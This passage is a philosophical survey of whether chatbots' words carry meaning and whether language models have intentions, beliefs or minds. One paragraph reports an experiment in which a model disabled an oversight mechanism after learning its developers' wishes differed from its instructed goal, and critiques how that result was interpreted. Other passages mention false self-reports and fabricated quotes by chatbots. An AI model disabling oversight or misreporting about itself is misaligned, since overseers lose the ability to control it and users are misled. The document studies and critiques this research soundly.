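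Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a complete cognitive agent, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second and argue that it doesn't hold for people either.

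Stone and Stojnić describe a quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She loses the point because what she said was false, not because it was meaningless, even though she never intended to say anything about rats. In another of their cases, a doctor sends a nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the words of the message. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word has its usual meaning if it comes from the right kind of process, one that selects it from a stock of words with a history in the language. They compare a chatbot to a chess program. We can treat what the program prints as chess moves, even though the program isn't intentionally following the rules.

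Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant and the doctor were trying to say something. These cases show that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended, but not that words can have meaning when nobody intended anything. The chess program is better evidence, because its moves count as moves under rules that people made. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise argues that a system may fail every test for having states of mind that are about something and still use words meaningfully, because the words already have meanings in a language that existed before the system.

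There is also a practical reason to side with them. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, then quoted lines she had never written. Its critics called these claims false, which they could hardly have done if the sentences had meant nothing.

This reply answers the argument about meaning without attributing intentions to models, and it also weakens an argument that they have them. Lederman and Mahowald took GPT-4's invention of "Marion Starlight" as possible evidence that it intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić imagine a person who writes the same text while trying to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the period, but gets the facts wrong. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, because the description fits him. If so, the fact that a name refers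 to someone is no evidence that its author intended it to refer to that person.

Stone and Stojnić see strong reasons to think that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Posttraining scores pieces of text, but it isn't guaranteed to consistently favour text that expresses one particular claim. The scores reflect what paid raters preferred, not what the present user believes. And a system that always looks for the highest-scoring reply may not be committed to communicating anything. These doubts are serious, but most of them concern what training rewards, so they don't show that a model could never have such an intention.

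### Intentions about other minds

A narrower argument allows that models may have intentions of some kind. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, grants that a model's sentences have their conventional meaning, and takes no position on whether models have intentions in general. He denies that they can have intentions about mental states, which Grice's condition requires:

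1. A system that learns only from statistical associations can't understand causes.
2. Language models learn only from statistical associations.
3. Understanding beliefs and intentions requires understanding what they cause and what causes them.
4. Therefore language models can't have intentions about anyone's beliefs or intentions.
5. Asserting or requesting something requires such intentions.
6. Therefore language models can't assert or request anything.

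The claim about associations comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that long dry spells caused people to pray and also tended to come before rain. Pearl writes do(prayer) for making people pray, as opposed to observing that they do. In this notation,

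P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

Tiehen thinks that language models know only how often things occur together, so they can't tell what causes what, even where minds are concerned. Someone who knew only how often prayer and rain occurred together couldn't tell whether praying would bring rain. On this view, a chatbot that a church used to answer prayer requests could write "Please God, make it rain" at the right moments, but it would not be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

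Models probably don't learn only from associations of this kind. Their training text contains reports of experiments and plain statements about causes, including the economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia. People learn most of what they know about causes from such reports and statements. Developers also train agents on the results of their own actions. A coding agent that changes a line and then sees the tests pass has intervened and observed the result. Even ordinary posttraining data includes people's reactions to text the model produced. Pearl's limit applies to a system that can only observe, so it doesn't show that a system trained in these ways can't learn about causes, though it may still learn badly.

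Tiehen has to explain why models do well on psychologists' tests of whether someone understands other minds. In one such test, a child hears that Sally put a marble in a basket and that Anne moved it to a box while Sally was away, and has to say where Sally will look for it. A 2023 study found that GPT-4 did as well on tasks of this type as six-year-olds. Tiehen suggests that the model had learned how words such as "believes" and "wants" are used with other words, a pattern it can observe directly, whereas children have to infer mental states that they can't see. He thinks a system that really understood minds would use that understanding all the time to get what it wanted. Because his case depends on how models behave, evidence that they regularly lied or made threats to achieve their goals would count strongly against it, and he names research on models that appear to deceive their trainers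 as relevant.

The argument would also exclude many animals. Tiehen notes Pearl's suggestion that most animals never get beyond association. If that is right, a dog that barks at the door has no intention about what its owner believes. Very young children are a harder case for anyone who relies on Grice, because they ask for things from about age one but usually fail the test about Sally's marble until about four. If Grice's condition implies that a two-year-old who says "more milk" hasn't asked for anything, we have reason to weaken the condition.

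But the dog may still intend to get outside, and the two-year-old to get the milk, since neither needs an intention about anyone's mind for that. Similarly, if Tiehen is right about everything, the shopping agent's message to the shop is not a request in Grice's sense, but the agent may still intend there to be beer in the fridge.

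## Are definitions of mind drawn too closely from human experience?

A condition as strict as Grice's may imply that two-year-olds can't ask for milk, but one that is too weak implies that a drinks machine displaying "insert coin" has asked for a coin. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block named both mistakes. A theory of mind is chauvinist if it excludes things that have mental states, and liberal if it includes things that don't.

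Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, which they have to take from some psychological theory. Block argues that if they use common-sense psychology, their definitions will attribute mental states to things that lack them. He imagines a human body whose head contains a team of little men instead of a brain. Each man has one simple job, such as pressing a certain button if a certain light comes on while the card on the wall reads "G". Together they make the body behave as a particular person would, but Block doubts that it feels anything.

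Functionalists could exclude this body by basing their definitions on the details of scientific human psychology instead, but then they would exclude too much. Suppose we meet Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and read our philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. They might, for instance, store answers in memory where we work them out each time. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians don't think.

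The same problem arises when a theory describes a mind's inputs and outputs. If the description mentions light reaching the eyes and movements of the legs, it excludes any intelligent snake, along with a shopping agent that receives and sends text. If it says only that there are inputs and outputs, a rich enough eccentric could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits matched the pattern of a person's mind. Block takes it as certain that the economy would still have no mental states. He doubts that any description avoids both mistakes, but he offers this as a challenge to functionalists, not as a proof.

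Block also relies on the principle that if our only reason to think something has a mind is that someone built it to work like us, then internal differences are a reason for doubt. Nobody built the Martians to resemble us, but pretraining rewards language models for producing what people would write. The principle therefore counts against relying on a chatbot's conversation alone as evidence of a mind. It has less force against experiments that change a model's internal states, because those give us a reason that doesn't depend on the resemblance.

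### Thinking known from the inside

Human experience needn't define thinking just because we first encounter thinking there. People knew flight from birds and insects long before they built aeroplanes, but aeroplanes also fly. It is natural to treat human experience as the standard because each of us knows about thinking first from our own case. Someone can tell that she has been thinking about beer without watching herself walk to the shop, but she has to work out from what other people say and do that they think too.

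To make experience part of the definition, one needs a claim about what thought is, and the theory of phenomenal intentionality supplies one. Kriegel, a philosopher who defends the theory, defines phenomenal intentionality as the aboutness that a mental state has purely because of what it is like to be in that state. Horgan and Tienson (2002) contrast this with a common view that experience and aboutness are independent, so that an itch feels like something without being about anything. As *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* explains, they claim that one kind of intentionality, which is everywhere in human mental life, depends on experience alone. On their view, the experience itself makes the state about one thing and not another, rather than merely being connected to its aboutness by a law of nature.

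This theory is attractive for two reasons. First, suppose you hear "A bat is stuck in the window" and think of the animal, then realise that the speaker means the sports equipment. The sounds are the same, but your experience of the sentence changes, and the change seems to lie in what you take it to be about. Second, the theory might solve a problem that its rivals face. If representation depends on causes or selection, it is hard to determine whether a toad's visual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Ruth seems able to tell what her own thoughts represent, and a defender can say that experience settles this where the causal facts do not.

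If thought gets its content in this way, there is a short argument against machine thought:

1. A thought has its content because it is an experience, or because it is related to experience in the right way.
2. The internal states of current models are not experiences and are not related to experience in the right way.
3. Therefore no internal state of a current model is a thought, a belief or an intention.

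The findings about Othello-GPT's board and the swapped animals would still be correct, but they would describe how a machine tracks things without thinking about them.

The first premise goes well beyond Horgan and Tienson's thesis that there is a kind of intentionality that depends on experience alone, which leaves room for other kinds. Someone who wants to exclude models has to show that thought requires this kind, and also has to explain Ruth's belief about the fridge during her meetings, when she isn't conscious of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, supporters hold that experience constitutes some intentional states and that the rest are related to it in some important way. Whether a model qualifies then depends on what that relation is. If a belief has to be able to produce conscious thoughts in its owner, a model without experience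 doesn't qualify. If a connection with other people's experience is enough, a model trained on the writing of people who have tasted beer might qualify, but a note on the fridge door might qualify too.

Bailey and Richards (2013) object to the theory itself in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*. If experience alone determines what a thought is about, two thoughts that feel exactly alike can't differ in content. They argue that nobody has established this, and that there is reason to doubt it for thoughts that aren't perceptions. It is hard to find any difference in feeling between thinking that a puzzle takes 1,023 moves and thinking that it takes 1,024. The bat example doesn't support the theory much, because understanding the sentence differently might cause the change in experience rather than consist in it.

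The second premise requires evidence that models have no experience. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that there is no generally accepted theory of consciousness that could provide it. They report a 2020 survey in which about 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034. These informed opinions make the premise reasonable, but they are not a test of any system. The argument could be sound, but it depends on a disputed theory of thought and on a judgement about experience that nobody knows how to check.

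### Standards that people would also fail

Cameron Buckner noticed in 2013 that scientists often compare animals with an idealised human being, a mistake he called "anthropofabulation". For example, a researcher might refuse to say that a chimpanzee knows what another chimpanzee can see because it relies on cues such as the direction of the head, even though people rely on the same cues. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar. If someone loses track of a long sentence and writes "is" for "are", linguists usually blame a lapse of attention and don't doubt that the person knows English grammar. It is a double standard to treat the same slip as proof that a model has no grasp of grammar.

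Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two further mistakes. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack it. This overlooks other causes of failure, just as a student may know the material but fail an exam from nerves.

In 2022, Lakretz and others tested people and language models on sentences in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". People did better at matching verbs to their subjects. But Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no explanation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers than the people had faced. The original comparison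 had measured both grasp of grammar and understanding of the task.

Other causes of failure lie inside the model. One experimental language model can refine its activations for more or fewer rounds before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The network that learned clock arithmetic had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it, so its scores on new sums underestimated what it had learned.

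Attributing a model's failure to a separate demand of the test can become an excuse for any failure. In 2023, Webb and others reported that models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which models did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf accept that counting is a separate demand. A critic can answer that coping with an unfamiliar alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy in general. The defence is convincing only if removing the supposed obstacle removes the failure, as it did in Lampinen's experiment.

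The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, assuming that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds by a method people don't use. Their example is an imaginary model that has learned a general way of adding numbers that differs from ours. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its two paths for adding 36 and 59, comes close to a real example. Requiring it to carry the 1 would mean failing it despite a correct sum. Millière and Rathkopf think the test should be how well the method works on new sums, which is also why they would deny that a stored table of answers can add.

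One objection is that human beings are the only clear example we have of thinking in language, so we can measure models only against them. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Ali Boyle, who treats human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They add that if the definition of an ability requires a human brain, no experiment could show that a computer has it. Searle would accept that result because he thinks the causal powers of brains matter, but he would need a reason for thinking so other than the definition itself.

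Dismissing models as "just" something can hide the same assumption. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer the claim that models are just next-token predictors by observing that, by the same reasoning, evolution made humans "just next-child producers". This is a good reply to the word "just", but it doesn't show that models have minds, because evolution also produced mindless organisms such as moss. Hussain and colleagues accept this limit and do not argue that models think.

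Hussain and colleagues also discuss the claim that a model is just a machine and that thinking is by definition human. Nobody can refute a definition, but biologists who accepted this one could not have discovered anything about thought in other animals. A milder sceptic might accept that machines could think but still demand a great deal of evidence. They reply that people tend to regard their own minds as special, and cite studies in which people preferred human advice to equally good or better advice from an algorithm. These studies only weakly support that reply, since someone can distrust an algorithm without having a view about whether it thinks.

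### Seeing minds where there are none

People also see intentions in things that have none. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. The psychologist Justin Barrett argues that evolution made us too quick to detect agents, because mistaking a predator for a bush is far more dangerous than mistaking a bush for a predator. If he is right, we will often sense intentions where there are none, and will do so more often than we miss real ones.

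Language makes the impression much stronger. Users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and sympathy, which researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing a face in the clouds. Coherent, responsive sentences normally come from someone with thoughts, so we perceive a mind behind them even when we know a program wrote them.

According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA stops seeming to understand us after a short conversation, while a modern chatbot continues to. This difference is real, but Freire and colleagues answer that a better imitation would also sustain the impression for longer. How long the impression lasts is good evidence about whether a system has a mind only if the impression would have faded had the system lacked one, and that is the point in dispute.

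Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that experts, too, commonly describe language models in human terms, and increasingly so. They argue that these terms carry assumptions, such as that a model has to reason in ordinary language or that tests designed for people are the right tests for models. Using a human test because we assume that the model is like us is anthropomorphism. If the model then fails and we conclude that it has no mind, we make an anthropocentric mistake as well.

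Research on apes, recounted in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), is a warning about what happens when scientists badly want to find a mind like their own. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her American Sign Language, of which she learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as a new phrase of her own. Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla, had learned more than a thousand signs and invented her own combinations.

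The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Unlike the other researchers, Terrace recorded the interactions between Nim and his trainers to count and analyse the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, as people had done with Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs that asked for an orange repeatedly, in no grammatical order. The simpler explanation that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted fitted this better than grammar did. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research collapsed.

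Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same faults in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. They think researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, use too few control conditions and seldom say what would count against their hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. When the model then found out that its developers wanted something different, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers wrote that models understood that they were scheming. But a model that simply obeyed its first instruction would have done the same, so the result is weak evidence about the model's own intentions until someone compares it with runs that lack the instruction.

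The comparison with apes has limits. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that models can't scheme, and they want better methods partly because they take the danger seriously. The ape studies also failed in a narrower way than it may appear. Nim's 16 signs are poor evidence of grammar but quite good evidence that he wanted an orange. The researchers went wrong by looking for a human ability and describing everything they saw in terms of it, when a simpler mental state would have explained the same behaviour. An agent's behaviour could likewise be good evidence that it has a plan but poor evidence that it has the resentment or ambition a person with that plan might have.

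### Why a model's own word counts for little

When a friend says she is tired, we normally believe her. Chatbots also describe their thoughts and feelings. One reason Shevlin (2026) gives in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* for treating these descriptions differently is that a model trained on human text would produce them whether or not it had an inner life.

By Bayes' rule, a report of a mental state is strong evidence for that state only if the report would be much less likely without it. Suppose that a chatbot would write "I've been thinking about your question" with probability 0.9 if it had thoughts and 0.85 if it had none. Reading the sentence should then multiply our odds that it has thoughts by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. If a person would say she has a headache with probability 0.8 when she has one and 0.02 when she doesn't, hearing her say so should multiply our odds that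 she has one by 40. The chatbot's sentence isn't evidence that it has no thoughts, since we should expect the sentence either way.

Ruth also learned to talk about her mind from other people. But she learned to say "I'm tired" partly on occasions when she was tired and her parents could see it, so her use of the words became tied to being tired. A model learns the words during pretraining without any such occasions.

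Shevlin's other reason is that models say false things about themselves. In 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small vending business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. The model was producing the kind of text a human shopkeeper might say. We can learn from a self-report only if we can independently check the state it describes, as researchers can in the experiments with injected thoughts.

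### Three frameworks for AI minds

Shevlin distinguishes three ways to respond when people attribute mental states to chatbots.

- Mindless machines: the attributions are false, and people should not make them.
- Mere roleplay: the attributions are not literally true, but they are useful, as they are when we discuss a character in a play.
- Minimal cognitive agents: some attributions are literally true, in particular those of beliefs, desires and intentions, though perhaps few others.

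Supporters of the first framework often argue that everything a model does can be explained as multiplying numbers, so we needn't mention beliefs. Shevlin replies with a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision. We can describe what a system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure, and all three descriptions can be true at once. When Ruth feels that a room is cold, she is detecting the temperature, her nervous system is comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and particular nerves are carrying those signals.

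The lower levels can still matter, because some of our concepts depend on them. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can solve puzzles that most people solve by picturing an object and rotating it. We say they solved the puzzle without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Shevlin calls concepts like this "deep" because they require a particular mechanism, and he counts pain and nausea among them. A "shallow" concept applies to anything that performs the right function. This limits the charge of mechanistic chauvinism. We would be wrong to require that a system add the way humans do, but we can reasonably require something like the human mechanism before we say it has imagery.

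Shevlin thinks the roleplay framework accounts well for a chatbot's claims about its body or emotions, but less well for how the performance works. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain why the character shouts. Base models, which drift from one voice to another, may need no such explanation. Shevlin compares them to a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a little of it, so the story has no author. This comparison fits less well for a fine-tuned assistant that keeps to one purpose while it searches the web and responds to what it finds.

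Shevlin favours the third framework, at least as a possibility worth developing, and the case for it depends on beliefs and intentions being shallow. He asks us to imagine aliens with industry and art but without hunger, pain or any emotion like ours. We would need new words for much of their psychology, but we could hardly make sense of their factories without supposing that they believed some things and intended others. This is a good reason to think that intention doesn't depend on human feelings. It doesn't show that intention is independent of every fact about how a system works, since we naturally picture the aliens as conscious and alive. Shevlin also sets aside whether models are conscious and whether their states are really about anything. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality think the answers to those questions settle whether models think or have intentions, so the three frameworks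 help organise the dispute with them but can't resolve it.

### Describing a profile

Another way to avoid both of Block's mistakes is to stop asking for a yes or no. Even human beliefs vary a great deal. Ruth's belief about where she left her glasses comes and goes without fuss, while a religious belief may last a lifetime and be painful to give up. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but often fail to draw the obvious conclusions, such as that someone must have carried out the swap. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such delusions lie between belief and imagination. Shevlin proposes that we describe belief along several dimensions, which would allow for comparisons like this one:

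| | Ruth | Language model | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Almost anything | Almost anything people write about | Chess |
| Combines with other states | Across subjects | Across subjects, though less reliably | Only within the game |
| How long new information lasts | Often for years | Often for one conversation | Until the position changes |
| Emotional weight | Sometimes great | No good evidence of any | None |

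A profile like this distinguishes a language model from a chess program without implying that the model believes things exactly as Ruth does. It also makes disagreements easier to test, because researchers can measure how long information lasts even if they disagree about what belief is.

But someone has to choose the dimensions, and the choice can bring either mistake back. If we include emotional weight because human beliefs have it, a calm alien will score badly for no good reason. If we leave out everything that distinguishes Ruth from a thermostat, the thermostat will score well. A total score would make this worse because it would hide which features matter most, and simply counting Williams's five properties of intention would have the same problem. Profiles are therefore more useful for describing a system's states than for deciding whether to call them beliefs.

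### Changing the concepts

Scientists sometimes change a concept when they find that it groups things badly. Vertebrate eyes detect light with one type of cell, and insect eyes use another. A biologist who studied only vertebrates might include the first type in the definition of vision, while one studying animals in general would define vision more broadly. Shevlin suggests that we could similarly look for a kind of state that human beings and language models share, with human belief as one variety of it.

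Block considered a similar project, which he called universal psychology. Scientists would start with the creatures that seem to have minds, look for laws that apply to most of them, and perhaps end up with a whole family of concepts resembling belief. But he noted that scientists need some idea of what has a mind to choose the first creatures, and if a theory supplies that idea, they are relying on the theory they hoped to test. If they include chatbots, they will look for laws that chatbots obey, but if they leave them out, the laws may concern sleep, hunger and growing up. Millière and Rathkopf are more hopeful. They expect concepts and discoveries to correct one another over many rounds, and think the result could include kinds of mental ability that no human has.

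New words can also imply too much. Yildirim and Paul proposed saying that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning that they have learned statistical connections that allow useful predictions, without the grounded understanding that people have. Goddu and others objected that models know nothing in the human sense, and that even the limited term would mislead people. They disagreed about which similarities between models and people justify using the word "knowledge", not about what models can predict.

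The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing about water from this difference in usage. The comparison is helpful when the choice of word has no practical consequences. But people punish one another for what they intended and trust one another because of what they believe. Shevlin says that someone who asks whether a chatbot understands her may not be satisfied with a report on its architecture. Redefining "understand" so that the answer is yes wouldn't tell her what she wanted to know either.

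### When there is no definite answer

Our present concepts may not determine whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Block expected that even a successful universal psychology would leave the mental status of many possible creatures indeterminate. In humans, the features of belief usually occur together. A person's belief that the fridge is empty, for example, responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs, guides action, lasts for a while and can become conscious. Nobody needed to decide which of these features was essential, so the ordinary meaning of "belief" may not specify it.

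Something similar happened to the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic parent. With in vitro fertilisation, a surrogate can give birth to a child from another woman's egg. Even when everyone knows all the biological facts, those facts don't settle which woman is really the mother, so courts and families have had to decide what the word should mean for different purposes.

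Indeterminacy of this kind is different from ignorance. We don't yet know how firmly most agents hold to their plans, but we can find out by experiment. If the word "intention" has no settled application to a system that follows a plan for hours but forgets it when the text runs out, we can learn from experiments only how long it keeps to the plan. Other cases are still clear, such as Ruth, who intends to buy beer, and her fridge, which doesn't intend to keep it cold.

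A supporter of phenomenal intentionality would reject the comparison with motherhood. On that view, whether a model has thoughts depends on whether it has experience, and people can't settle that by agreeing on how to use a word. If the view is right, there may be a definite answer that we couldn't learn even from complete information about a model's causal roles. But if thought depends only on those roles, we could know everything about how a model works and still have to decide whether to call it thinking.
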